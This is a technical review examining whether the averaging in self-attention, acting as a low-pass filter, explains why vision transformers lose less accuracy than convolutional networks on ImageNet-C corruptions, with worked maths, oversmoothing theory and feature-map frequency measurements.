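# Does low-pass filtering explain why vision transformers resist image corruptions? Tests with blurred convolutional networks

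## The low-pass explanation and how blurred convolutional networks test it

Most modern image classifiers are either convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters across the image, or vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them through self-attention. Noise, blur, fog and heavy compression make both less accurate, but ViTs often lose less accuracy than CNNs do. The low-pass explanation attributes this to the averaging inside self-attention. Averaging smooths out fine-grained variation, which is a large part of what noise adds to an image. If that is the cause, inserting a plain blur into a CNN should give it much of the same resistance.

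### Spatial frequency and filters

Spatial frequency measures how fast brightness varies across an image. A row of eight pixels with brightness values 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 has a spatial frequency of 0 because its brightness does not vary. In the row 6 4 6 4 6 4 6 4, brightness varies as fast as the pixel grid allows, completing one cycle every two pixels. A full cycle counts as 2π, so this row has a frequency of π per pixel, and a row that completes a cycle every four pixels has a frequency of π/2. This scale from 0 to π is called normalised frequency. The discrete Fourier transform splits any row into a sum of such waves, and it does the same in two directions for an image or a feature map (the grid of vectors that a network layer produces, one per image position).

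Broad shapes and shading in an image have low frequencies, while edges, texture and grain include high frequencies. Most of a typical photograph's energy is at low frequencies. Noise that is independent at each pixel has equal energy at every frequency, so it obscures the photograph mainly at high frequencies.

A low-pass filter keeps slow variation and weakens fast variation. The simplest one replaces each pixel with the mean of itself and its right-hand neighbour. This leaves the constant row unchanged and turns the alternating row into 5 5 5 5. The filter multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency ω by cos(ω/2), which is 1 at frequency 0, about 0.71 at π/2 and 0 at π. A high-pass filter does the reverse. Taking half the difference between neighbours, for example, turns the constant row into zeros and leaves the alternating row varying as much as before.

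Low-pass filtering removes detail along with noise. The two-pixel mean halves the variance of independent noise, but it also turns the sharp edge in 0 0 0 8 8 8 into 0 0 4 8 8. Filtering helps a classifier only if the noise did more harm than the lost detail does.

### Convolution and self-attention

A convolution computes each output from a small neighbourhood of inputs:

$$y_n = \sum_k w_k \, x_{n+k}$$

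Training sets the weights $w_k$, which are then the same at every position and for every image. The weights can be negative, so a convolution can be low-pass, high-pass or something in between. For example, weights of (½, ½) give the averaging filter above, which is low-pass, and (½, −½) give the differencing filter, which is high-pass.

Self-attention also forms weighted sums, but it computes the weights afresh for each image. Every position $i$ has a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are three learned linear transformations of that position's vector. With $d$ the length of the query, the output is

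$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

The second expression is the softmax function. For example, it turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one. Each output is therefore a weighted average of the values, and no choice of scores can make a single attention matrix subtract one position from another. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves a formal version of this point, that every softmax matrix is a low-pass filter.

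The standard CNN in this literature is ResNet, in particular ResNet-50, which has about 23 million parameters. It has several stages of convolutions, each of which begins by shrinking the grid and increasing the number of values per position. Shortcut connections add a block's input to its output. The network averages over the whole remaining grid before it classifies.

A ViT typically cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. One linear map turns each patch into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of identical blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a small network that processes each position separately, again with shortcuts. The grid keeps its size throughout. An additional vector, the class token, collects the information for the final decision. DeiT is a ViT trained with heavy data augmentation, meaning random alterations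 of the training images. Its small version, DeiT-S, has 22 million parameters, which makes it a natural choice for comparison with ResNet-50.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Researchers usually measure robustness to corruption on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C consists of the validation images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 categories, altered by 15 types of corruption at five severities each. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and ask researchers to state whether they have done so.

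For a network $f$ and a corruption type $c$, let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that the network misclassifies at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an older CNN, keeps intrinsically hard corruptions from dominating the score. If a network had error rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% on one corruption, and AlexNet had 55, 65, 70, 75 and 85%, the network's CE would be 250/350, or 71.4 on the percentage scale that papers use. The mean corruption error (mCE) averages the CE over the 15 corruption types, and lower is better.

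Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 values show how much each group of corruptions can matter. The last column is each group's sum divided by 15.

| Group | CE of ResNet-50 by type | Points of mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 | 16.3 |
| Blur | defocus 75, glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 | 21.5 |
| Weather | snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 | 18.4 |
| Digital | contrast 71, elastic 85, pixelation 77, JPEG 77 | 20.7 |

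The total is 76.9, while the published mCE is 76.7. The difference comes from rounding the individual values. Noise accounts for barely a fifth of the score.

An mCE can also fall because a network classifies better in general, so Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative version that first subtracts each network's error on clean images. Comparisons across papers are also approximate, because research groups have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out.

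### The low-pass account

By 2021 several groups had reported that transformers resist corruption better than CNNs. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (Morrison, Gilby and colleagues, 2021) found transformers more robust than ResNet-50 and than MLP-Mixers, which mix information across patches without attention. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) measured a mean corruption error (mCE) of 54.6 for DeiT-S and 76.7 for ResNet-50, a model of nearly equal size.

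Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, studied adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes that an attacker optimises against a particular network. They filtered the perturbations to keep only low or only high frequencies, then raised the attack radius (the largest change allowed to any pixel) from 0.001 to 0.01. With low-frequency perturbations, a ResNet-50 variant and ViT-B/16 each lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy. With high-frequency ones, the ResNet fell from 47.7% to 3.3%, while the transformer fell from 66.3% to 33.4%. That is a large difference, but these are worst-case perturbations, unlike the random noise in ImageNet-C.

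*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, ICLR 2022) set out to explain these results and two others: that attention layers improve the accuracy of CNNs, and that they help most near the end of a network. Park and Kim proposed that self-attention is a trainable form of spatial smoothing. They argued that attention layers act as low-pass filters and convolutions as high-pass filters. They credited the robustness of transformers to the averaging of many feature-map points, which works like an ensemble of predictions, and to a flatter loss landscape (the training error changes more gently as the weights change), rather than to frequency alone. Loss of high frequencies was one sign of this averaging. Later work treats low-pass filtering more directly as the cause of robustness. For example, *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) likens attention to a built-in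 denoiser and proposes giving CNNs the low-frequency features they lack.

Stated so that experiments can bear on it, the low-pass account has three premises:

1. Attenuation: self-attention weakens the high-frequency content of feature maps.
2. Protection: weakening that content limits the harm that high-frequency corruption does to the classification.
3. Attribution: this protection is what gives transformers their lower corruption error.

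Attenuation has the strongest theoretical support, because of the softmax argument. But Park and Kim caution that a proof about the softmax matrix does not guarantee that a whole attention block acts as a low-pass filter. For example, the shortcut around the attention layer carries the unsmoothed input forward.

Low-pass filtering of the feature map does not obviously protect a ViT against high-frequency corruptions, because a high frequency in the feature map is different from a high frequency in the image. On the 14 × 14 grid of a ViT, the fastest possible variation alternates from one patch to the next and repeats every 32 pixels, which is a frequency of only π/16 on the pixel grid. Independent pixel noise still reaches the high frequencies of the feature map, because the linear map at the input turns the noise in each patch into a random offset of that patch's vector. These offsets are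 unrelated from patch to patch, so averaging over patches shrinks them. However, a perfectly regular alternation from pixel to pixel adds the same offset to every patch, so it arrives in the feature map at frequency 0 and averaging across patches does not remove it. The low-pass explanation is therefore a good argument for protection against irregular noise, but a weaker one for protection against high-frequency patterns in general.

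Vision transformers might also resist noise because they rely less on the fine texture it corrupts, whether or not any of their layers filter. They do seem to rely on texture less. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) finds that CNN accuracy depends more on the high frequencies of the input image than ViT accuracy does. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) reports that ViT-B beats ResNet on the low-frequency components of images, and suggests that stacked attention layers are the reason. Neither result separates the effect of filtering by attention from the effect of the training recipe (augmentation, optimiser, schedule and pretraining data).

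### What a blurred convolutional network can show

If all three premises hold and the two families don't differ in any other important way, low-pass filtering is enough to explain transformers' robustness, and a CNN that receives it should approach a transformer's mCE. To test this, experimenters insert a fixed blur into a CNN's feature maps, train the network with an unchanged recipe and score it on ImageNet-C. Park and Kim (2021), in *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles*, mostly used a 2 × 2 box blur, which replaces each point with the mean of four neighbouring points. Its weights, like softmax weights, are positive and sum to one. BlurPool blurs before a layer discards grid points, to prevent aliasing (false coarse patterns that subsampling creates), and spatial smoothing bounds the feature values before averaging them.

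The low-pass explanation also predicts that the gains should be largest on the three noise types, which have much of their energy at high frequencies. Gains should be small or absent on the four blur types, because a blurred photograph has already lost its fine detail and further blurring would remove mostly useful signal. They should also be small for fog and contrast changes, which mostly alter low frequencies. Pixelation and JPEG compression both destroy detail and add artificial block edges, so the explanation makes no firm prediction for them. An even gain across all 15 types would suggest that the blur had simply produced a better classifier, which can be checked using the error on clean images.

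This prediction is hard to reconcile with the size of the gap. Even a low-pass filter that eliminated every error on noisy images would lower ResNet-50's mCE by only 16.3 points, and DeiT-S is 22.1 points ahead. At least 5.8 points of the DeiT-S advantage must therefore come from blur, weather and digital corruptions. A more plausible improvement, say from noise CEs in the low 80s to 50, would lower mCE by 6.3 points, or 29% of the gap. To explain the whole gap, filtering would also have to help substantially on corruptions other than noise.

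A convenient summary of any such experiment is the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{share} = \frac{mCE_{\text{CNN}} - mCE_{\text{CNN with blur}}}{mCE_{\text{CNN}} - mCE_{\text{transformer}}}$$

The size of the gap depends heavily on the training recipe. The ResNet-50 that Naseer and colleagues scored at 76.7 was trained without strong augmentation, while DeiT-S was trained with it. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, an augmentation method designed for robustness, scored 65.3, which cuts the gap to 10.7 points. A blur that lowers the score by 4.7 points would close 21% of the gap for the first ResNet-50 and 44% for the second. The gap reversed when the same group trained both networks on a stylised ImageNet that lacks local texture cues, where DeiT-S did worse than ResNet-50, at 84.0 against 77.3.

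Pretraining has a similar effect. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, compared ViTs with ResNets after training on datasets of different sizes. With about 1.3 million images, the ViTs were less robust on ImageNet-C than ResNets of comparable size. With 12.8 million, most ViTs were more robust, and with 300 million they outperformed the ResNets on most corruptions. All of these ViTs use softmax weights that are positive and sum to one, so averaging by attention cannot guarantee a lower corruption error on its own. It may still help once a network has learned good features. CNNs can also become much more robust without attention or added blur. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, list an mCE of 58.27 for BiT, a wide ResNet with large-scale pretraining, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50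 and 45.45 for ViT-L/16.

With the recipe matched, a blurred CNN that came close to transformer mCE, with the predicted pattern across corruption types, would strongly support protection. It would also make attribution plausible, because filtering would have proved strong enough to produce the effect. Closing part of the gap would support protection but count against attribution as a complete explanation. The fraction closed would be only a rough guide to how much of the transformer's advantage filtering explains, since a fixed blur may filter more or less than attention does. No improvement would cast doubt on protection, but the blur might have been too weak, since a handful of 2 × 2 blurs is weak filtering compared with a dozen layers that can average over 196 patches. Measurements showing that the blur removed high frequencies from the feature maps would make that explanation less likely.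 None of these outcomes tests attenuation, which is a claim about transformers and has to be measured in them.

A gain from blur also does not establish that attention works the same way. Blurring before downsampling reduces aliasing, but a plain ViT does no downsampling between its blocks, so attention there cannot provide this benefit. Blur also changes how the network trains. Park and Kim found that it flattens the loss landscape, so a blurred CNN may benefit from better weights as well as cleaner feature maps at test time. Finally, a fixed blur averages adjacent values, even across an edge, whereas attention can give most of its weight to similar patches anywhere in the image. Park and Kim regard this dependence on the input, which a fixed blur lacks, as the key feature of self-attention, rather than its long range.

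## What the mathematics says about self-attention as a low-pass filter

The theorem behind the attenuation premise comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues. Their paper, *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, is about why very deep ViTs stop improving, not about corruption robustness, and their definition of a low-pass filter suits that question. They split a row of tokens (the vectors, one per patch, that pass through the blocks) into its mean and everything else, and count everything else as high frequency. A gentle gradient across the image therefore counts as high frequency, just as an alternation from patch to patch does.

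### The theorem

Take one channel of the feature map as a row $z$ of $n$ values. Let $DC[z]$ be the constant row that holds the mean of $z$ at every position, and let $HC[z] = z - DC[z]$. A function $f$ is a low-pass filter in this sense if, for every $z$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{\lVert HC[f^t(z)]\rVert_2}{\lVert DC[f^t(z)]\rVert_2} = 0$$

where $f^t$ means $f$ applied $t$ times in succession. The theorem is that for any real $n \times n$ matrix of scores $P$, the attention matrix $A = \text{softmax}(P)$ is such a filter. It puts no condition on the image, the queries or the keys. But it concerns only the limit of applying the same matrix again and again, and sets no minimum on what a single application removes.

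The proof starts from two properties of a softmax matrix $A$: its entries are positive and each row sums to one. Since the rows sum to one, multiplying a constant vector by $A$ leaves it unchanged, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The Perron–Frobenius theorem for positive matrices then guarantees that every other eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in magnitude. Each pass multiplies the other components of the input by these smaller eigenvalues, so they shrink toward zero. Only a constant vector remains, and its value is a fixed weighted average of the inputs.

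The theorem holds only if that weighted average is not zero. Suppose two tokens have values 1 and −1, and each puts weight 0.7 on itself and 0.3 on the other. Every pass multiplies both values by 0.4, but their mean stays zero, so the ratio never falls. The weighted average is nonzero for almost any real input.

A ViT computes a new attention matrix in every layer. Wang and colleagues show in a corollary that the product of several softmax matrices is also a low-pass filter, because it too has positive entries and rows that sum to one. But the definition of a low-pass filter still concerns applying the whole product infinitely many times, while an image goes through the stack once.

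Whether self-attention acts as a low-pass filter depends on its weights. Four tokens with values 1, 3, 1, 3 have a mean of 2, and the remainder −1, 1, −1, 1 is a wave at frequency π, the highest the grid can represent. Uniform attention puts weight ¼ on each token and outputs 2, 2, 2, 2, which removes the wave in one pass. If each token instead averages only itself and the other token with the same value, with weight ½ on each, the output is 1, 3, 1, 3. These weights are also non-negative and sum to one, but they leave the highest frequency unchanged.

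Softmax weights cannot be exactly zero, but they can come close. If 1% of each token's weight leaks to the tokens with the other value, the output is 1.02, 2.98, 1.02, 2.98, so each pass keeps 98% of the wave. A score gap of about 4.6 between like and unlike tokens produces this leak. Twelve passes, the depth of DeiT-S, would keep 78% of the wave, and removing 99% of it would take about 228 passes. The theorem holds for this matrix, but 12 layers are too few to approach its limit.

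A single pass cannot produce an output outside the range of the input values, but it can increase the spread around the mean. If the tokens are 0, 0, 0, 4 and the third puts nearly all its weight on the fourth while the others keep their values, the output is close to 0, 0, 4, 4. The sum of squared deviations from the mean rises from 12 to about 16.

### What survives one layer

Wang and colleagues also give a bound for one layer. With $X$ the matrix of tokens, $W_V$ the matrix that turns tokens into values, and $\alpha$ the largest absolute score before the softmax,

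$$\lVert HC[AXW_V]\rVert_F \le \sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\lVert W_V\rVert_2\,\lVert HC[X]\rVert_F$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\lVert W_V\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which $W_V$ can stretch a vector. The square root in the formula equals 1 when all scores are zero and approaches $\sqrt{n}$ as scores grow. With 196 tokens, it is 2.7 at $\alpha = 1$ and 13.9 at $\alpha = 5$.

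Since the square root is never below 1, the bound guarantees a loss of high frequencies only if $W_V$ shrinks every vector. If $\lVert W_V\rVert_2$ is below $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.071 for 196 tokens, the loss is guaranteed for any attention scores. But a matrix that small would shrink the mean too, so the loss would not be evidence of filtering. The bound is also loose for uniform attention, which removes everything except the mean, but for which the bound only limits the output's high-frequency content to $\lVert W_V\rVert_2$ times the input's.

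The same method extends to the other parts of a transformer block:

- **Multiple heads.** A block runs $H$ attention operations in parallel, each with its own weights, and combines them linearly. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the largest stretches of the value and output matrices, the factor in front of $\lVert HC[X]\rVert_F$ becomes $\sigma_1\sigma_2H$ times the square root.
- **Shortcut.** Adding the block's input to the attention output raises the factor by 1, so it always exceeds 1.
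- **Feed-forward network.** The small per-position network multiplies the factor by $\sigma_3$, the most by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. With a shortcut of its own, $\sigma_3$ is also above 1.

Wang and colleagues conclude that heads, shortcuts and feed-forward networks only slow the loss of high frequencies. In their view, these parts amplify low and high frequencies alike, so attention keeps diluting the high ones as depth grows. The bounds don't establish this, because they are all upper limits on the high-frequency part, and a limit above 1 allows that part to grow. They also contain no information about how fast the mean grows, which the ratio in the definition depends on.

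The feed-forward network can even create high frequencies that its input lacks. For example, the row 1, 0, −1, 0 has frequency π/2. A network with two rectified units can compute absolute values exactly, which turns this row into 1, 0, 1, 0, the sum of a constant ½ and a wave at frequency π.

### The dispute over oversmoothing

Oversmoothing is the tendency of tokens to become alike with depth. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) rejects the claim that it is inevitable. The disagreement is about the role of the shortcut connection.

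Suppose a block with one channel adds $h$ times the attention output to its input, where $h$ is learned. Uniform attention on the input 1, 3, 1, 3 gives 2 everywhere, so the block outputs 2, 4, 2, 4 when $h = ½$ and 0, 2, 0, 2 when $h = −½$. The wave's amplitude stays 1 in both cases, but its ratio to the mean falls from ½ to ⅓ when $h$ is positive and rises to 1 when $h$ is negative. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, which uses this ratio, a block with the same attention matrix smooths or sharpens depending on the sign of $h$.

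Dovonon and colleagues prove a general version for a block without layer normalisation (the step that rescales each token's vector) or a feed-forward network. Their block computes

$$X_\ell = X_{\ell-1} + A X_{\ell-1} W_V W_{\text{proj}}$$

with the same positive, diagonalisable $A$ and the same weights in every layer. Here the eigenvalues of $W_V W_{\text{proj}}$ do the work of $h$. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda^A$ under attention and $\lambda^H$ under the weights grows by a factor $1 + \lambda^H\lambda^A$ per layer, and after many layers the fastest-growing pattern dominates. If that is the constant pattern, for which $\lambda^A = 1$, all tokens converge to the same vector. This happens when every $\lambda^H$ is positive. If every $\lambda^H$ lies between −1 and 0, the pattern with the smallest $\lambda^A$ wins and the tokens stay different, although they all become multiples of a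 single vector. Without the shortcut, convergence to one vector is guaranteed, in agreement with Wang and colleagues.

They also measured trained models. In four trained for ImageNet (ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-B and DeiT-III-L), the ratio of high-frequency content to the mean fell with depth, as did the other measures of token diversity, though the effective rank of the feature matrix stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. A small ViT for CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny images, became less smooth with depth. Its attention layers still lowered the ratio by 0.165, but its feed-forward layers raised it by 0.425. This is consistent with attention layers attenuating high frequencies, but it counts against extending that claim to the whole network.

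Like the theorem it criticises, the analysis by Dovonon and colleagues describes behaviour at infinite depth, and they could not extend it to layer normalisation or feed-forward networks without further assumptions. When they trained models with the eigenvalues restricted to the smoothing or the sharpening range, the ratio changed as predicted on CIFAR-100 but barely changed on ImageNet. They suggest that the cause may be negative layer-normalisation weights, which can reverse the predicted behaviour.

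Later papers mostly agree about attention on its own but disagree about the complete network. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes an exponential collapse under pure attention, which sparse or local attention, shortcuts and layer normalisation can slow. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) constructs value matrices that, with shortcuts and layer normalisation, keep tokens distinct through every layer even when attention is uniform. The construction requires at least as many channels as tokens. It also uses causal attention, in which each token averages only itself and earlier tokens, so it does not apply directly to a ViT. According to the paper, a trained transformer is unlikely to learn the simplest such configuration.

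In practice the collapse seems to be partial. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) finds a group of almost perfectly aligned tokens in trained ViTs, alongside others that stay apart. *Spec²R* (2026) reports that DeiT-III progressively adds high-frequency spatial variation across its blocks, which seems to contradict the falling ratio that Dovonon and colleagues measured in a model of the same family. Both could be right, because the ratio falls if the mean grows faster than the variation.

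### Averaging over similar tokens

Park and Kim reach the low-pass claim by another route, which starts from ensembles of networks. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks for the same input, and so reduces the random error of each. Running many networks is expensive, so a cheaper method runs one network per input and averages its predictions over similar inputs:

$$p(y \mid x_0) \approx \sum_i \pi(x_i \mid x_0)\, p(y \mid x_i, w_i)$$

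The weight $\pi(x_i \mid x_0)$ measures how similar input $x_i$ is to $x_0$, and $w_i$ denotes the network weights used for $x_i$. Park and Kim apply this weighted average inside a single CNN. They treat each point of a feature map as a prediction and its neighbours as predictions for similar inputs, since adjacent parts of an image tend to look alike. Averaging over similar inputs then blurs the feature map.

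Self-attention has the same form. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ take the place of $\pi$, because they are positive, sum to one and grow with the match between query and key. The values $v_j$ take the place of the predictions. Park and Kim therefore expect attention to reduce variance and weaken high frequencies, as they prove or argue that ensembles do.

Self-attention and ensembling both take weighted averages, which makes it plausible that attention reduces errors as an ensemble does, but doesn't prove it. All the members of an ensemble predict the same quantity, so the differences among them are errors, and averaging should remove them. Two patches of a photograph may differ because one shows a dog and the other shows grass. Averaging removes that difference too, unless the weights favour patches with the same content. The benefit therefore depends on how well learned similarity separates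 error from content, which positive weights alone don't determine.

Abdullaev, Tkachenko and Nguyen (2025), in *Revisiting Transformers with Insights from Image Filtering and Boosting*, treat self-attention as denoising more formally. They model each patch as a clean patch plus independent noise and estimate the clean patch by weighted least squares, which gives a weighted average of the noisy patches. Self-attention outputs exactly such an estimate when it has a single layer, a single head and identity matrices for the query, key and value maps.

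Self-attention resembles the bilateral filter, which weights pixels by closeness in both position and brightness, and non-local means, which compares whole patches wherever they lie. Both give more weight to similar pixels or patches, which limits the blurring of edges. The two-pixel mean from the previous section smeared the edge in 0 0 0 8 8 8, whereas an average over equal values would leave it intact. If attention works in this way, it can remove noise without being low-pass on the image grid.

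Self-attention in real transformers does not exactly match a bilateral filter. Abdullaev and colleagues show that the attention scores in a standard transformer also contain a term that compares one token's content with another's position, which a bilateral filter lacks. They tested the robustness of modified versions of DeiT with adversarial attacks, so their image results do not apply directly to ImageNet-C.

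Part of the disagreement over whether attention is low-pass comes from different meanings of frequency. *FAiT* (2026), a paper on forecasting time series, treats the tokens as a graph whose links are the attention weights, and takes the eigenvalue of each pattern as the share that attention lets through. Low frequency then means that strongly linked tokens have similar values. If each token attends only to tokens with the same value, the row 1, 3, 1, 3 has eigenvalue 1 and counts as just as smooth as a constant row, although it alternates as fast as possible on the image grid. *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) splits every attention matrix into the uniform average and a remainder, which it classes as a high-pass filter. That remainder vanishes only when attention is uniform. *Frequency-Dynamic Attention Modulation for Dense Prediction* (2025) treats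 low-pass filtering as inherent to attention and compensates by adding an inverted filter.

### From pixels to tokens

Because the finest pattern on the token grid spans 32 pixels, image noise can reach attention only through the patch embedding, the linear map at the input. The map acts as a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time. Consider one row of pixels and one output channel with weights $e_0, \dots, e_{15}$. For a wave of frequency $\omega$, written as $e^{i\omega p}$ at pixel $p$, token $m$ receives

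$$\sum_{k=0}^{15} e_k\, e^{i\omega(16m+k)} = e^{i(16\omega)m}\,E(\omega), \qquad E(\omega) = \sum_{k=0}^{15} e_k\, e^{i\omega k}$$

The wave's phase advances by $16\omega$ from one token to the next. A token grid can only represent frequencies up to π, so higher frequencies alias to values within that range. A slow wave at 0.1π per pixel advances by 1.6π per token, and a fast wave at 0.9π per pixel advances by 14.4π. Both are indistinguishable from 0.4π on the token grid, so attention affects them in the same way, provided that they reach the same channel.

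A filter that removed everything above π/2 on the token grid would remove half of all pixel frequencies, in narrow bands spread from the lowest frequencies to the highest, so it would act very differently from a low-pass filter on the image.

The embedding weights, through $E(\omega)$, determine how much of each pixel frequency reaches the tokens. If all 16 weights are 1/16, the embedding passes 23% of a wave's amplitude at 0.1π and only 4% at 0.9π. If the weights alternate between 1/16 and −1/16, these percentages swap. Adding high-frequency noise to the pixels therefore partly tests the patch embedding, so its trained kernels have to be examined separately.

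If each pixel has independent noise of variance $\sigma_p^2$, the noise in a token channel has variance $\sigma_p^2$ times the sum of the squared embedding weights. This noise is independent from token to token, so it has equal energy at every token-grid frequency. An embedding that averages the 256 pixels of a patch cuts the noise's standard deviation by a factor of 16 before any attention.

### How much independent noise attention removes

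Suppose each value $v_j$ contains independent noise $\varepsilon_j$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and hold the attention weights fixed. The cross terms vanish because the noises are independent, which leaves

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\varepsilon_j\Big) = \sum_j A_{ij}^2\,\text{Var}(\varepsilon_j) = \sigma^2\sum_j A_{ij}^2$$

Since the weights sum to one, the sum of their squares ranges from $1/n$ for uniform attention to 1 for attention to a single token.

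| Attention pattern over 196 tokens | Sum of squared weights | Standard deviation of noise left |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all 196 | 0.005 | 7% |
| Uniform over 49 | 0.020 | 14% |
| Uniform over 10 | 0.100 | 32% |
| Half on one token, half spread over the rest | 0.251 | 50% |
| All on one token | 1 | 100% |

The formula does not involve frequency. In the four-token example, when attention is only between equal tokens, the squared weights sum to ½² + ½² = ½. This halves the noise variance by removing the noise at frequency π/2, and it leaves the wave at π unchanged. Uniform attention would cut the variance to a quarter, but it would also erase the difference between 1 and 3.

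Real attention falls short of 1/196 mainly because its weights are uneven. Abdullaev and colleagues report from inspecting attention maps that most heads in the last layer of DeiT tend to focus on the region with the strongest signal, but they don't measure how concentrated the attention is. Uneven weights are not necessarily a defect, since a token gains little from averaging with patches that show something else.

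Correlation between tokens also limits how much noise attention can remove. If the noise in every pair of tokens has correlation $\rho$, the remaining variance is $\sigma^2[\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_j A_{ij}^2]$, which cannot fall below $\rho\sigma^2$ however widely attention spreads. With $\rho = 0.2$, uniform attention over 196 tokens leaves 20% of the variance, compared with 0.5% for independent noise. Attention also produces such correlation because its outputs share inputs, so later layers have less independent noise to remove. Averaging does not reduce a brightness change that shifts every patch equally, because its correlation is 1.

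The noise also changes the weights, which the formula treats as fixed. Abdullaev and colleagues bound the expected change in the softmax output when its scores contain independent noise, and find that the change need not vanish as the number of tokens grows. They studied the stray term that compares content with position, but image noise also enters the scores, through both the query and the key.

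Finally, the shortcut adds each token's own noise back after the averaging. For a block that adds $h$ times the attention output to its input, the noise variance is $\sigma^2(1 + 2hA_{ii} + h^2\sum_j A_{ij}^2)$. With $h = 1$ and uniform attention over 196 tokens, this is 1.015 times the input variance. Content that all the tokens share doubles in size, so it stands out more from the noise, but content that differs between tokens does not grow. Abdullaev and colleagues prove a similar improvement in signal-to-noise ratio for blocks with shortcuts, but they assume that attention shrinks noise more than signal.

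Convolutional networks can also average over positions. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, ResNet-50 ends with a uniform average over a 7 × 7 grid, so the sum of squared weights is 1/49. Park and Kim describe this final average as an extreme case of spatial smoothing. But a ViT can average over the whole image from its first block, before later layers have processed the noise.

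## Frequency measurements on trained transformers and convolutional networks

We cannot tell from the theory how much a trained transformer smooths its feature maps, because that depends on the attention weights, value matrices and shortcuts it has learned. Researchers have therefore measured the spectrum of each layer's feature map in trained networks, added noise of a chosen frequency to the input images, and removed a range of frequencies from those images. The feature-map spectra provide evidence on attenuation, the claim that attention weakens high frequencies. The noise and filtering tests can show whether transformers cope better when high frequencies are corrupted or missing, but not which component is responsible.

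### Fourier amplitude of feature maps

In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim passed entire test sets through trained networks and took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the feature map after each layer. They averaged the amplitudes over channels and read them along the diagonal from the zero frequency, which holds the mean, to the corner (π, π), which holds a chequerboard. The relative log amplitude compares the two ends of that diagonal:

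$$\Delta = \log|\hat z(\pi,\pi)| - \log|\hat z(0,0)|$$

where $\hat z$ is the transform of the feature map. In one dimension, the row 1, 3, 1, 3 has amplitude 8 at frequency 0 (the sum of its values) and 4 at π (the sum with alternating signs), so Δ = log ½, or −0.69. If an attention layer turns the row into 1.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2.5, the amplitudes become 8 and 2, and Δ falls to −1.39. A fall of 0.69 means that the alternation has halved relative to the mean.

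In a ViT on ImageNet, Δ fell in almost every attention layer and rose in the feed-forward networks between them. ResNet's convolutions also raised it. Park and Kim found the same general pattern in the transformers PiT, which shrinks its grid in stages as a CNN does, and Swin, which restricts attention to small windows. These results agree with Dovonon and colleagues' measurements in a small CIFAR-100 model.

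The early attention layers, however, raise the high-frequency amplitude, as convolutions do. This does not contradict the theorem about softmax matrices, which applies to infinitely repeated application of the matrices and leaves out the value matrix and the shortcut. But it counts against the low-pass account, because image noise enters a ViT at the patch embedding and reaches the early layers first. Park and Kim cite this as an argument for hybrid networks that use convolutions early and attention late.

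Δ is a ratio, so it can change without any filtering. Adding 10 to every value of 1, 3, 1, 3 gives 11, 13, 11, 13, which varies just as much, but Δ drops from −0.69 to −2.48 because the mean is larger. Subtracting 1.9 from the original values brings the mean close to zero and raises Δ to about 2.3. The summary value also covers only the two ends of the diagonal, so a layer could remove most of the frequencies in between without changing it.

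The same normalised frequency also corresponds to different sizes in the image. In ResNet-50, a wave at π repeats every 8 pixels on the first stage's 56 × 56 grid and about every 64 pixels on the last stage's 7 × 7 grid. On a ViT's grid, it repeats every 32 pixels in every layer. It is therefore safer to compare the change across one layer within a network than the heights of two networks' curves.

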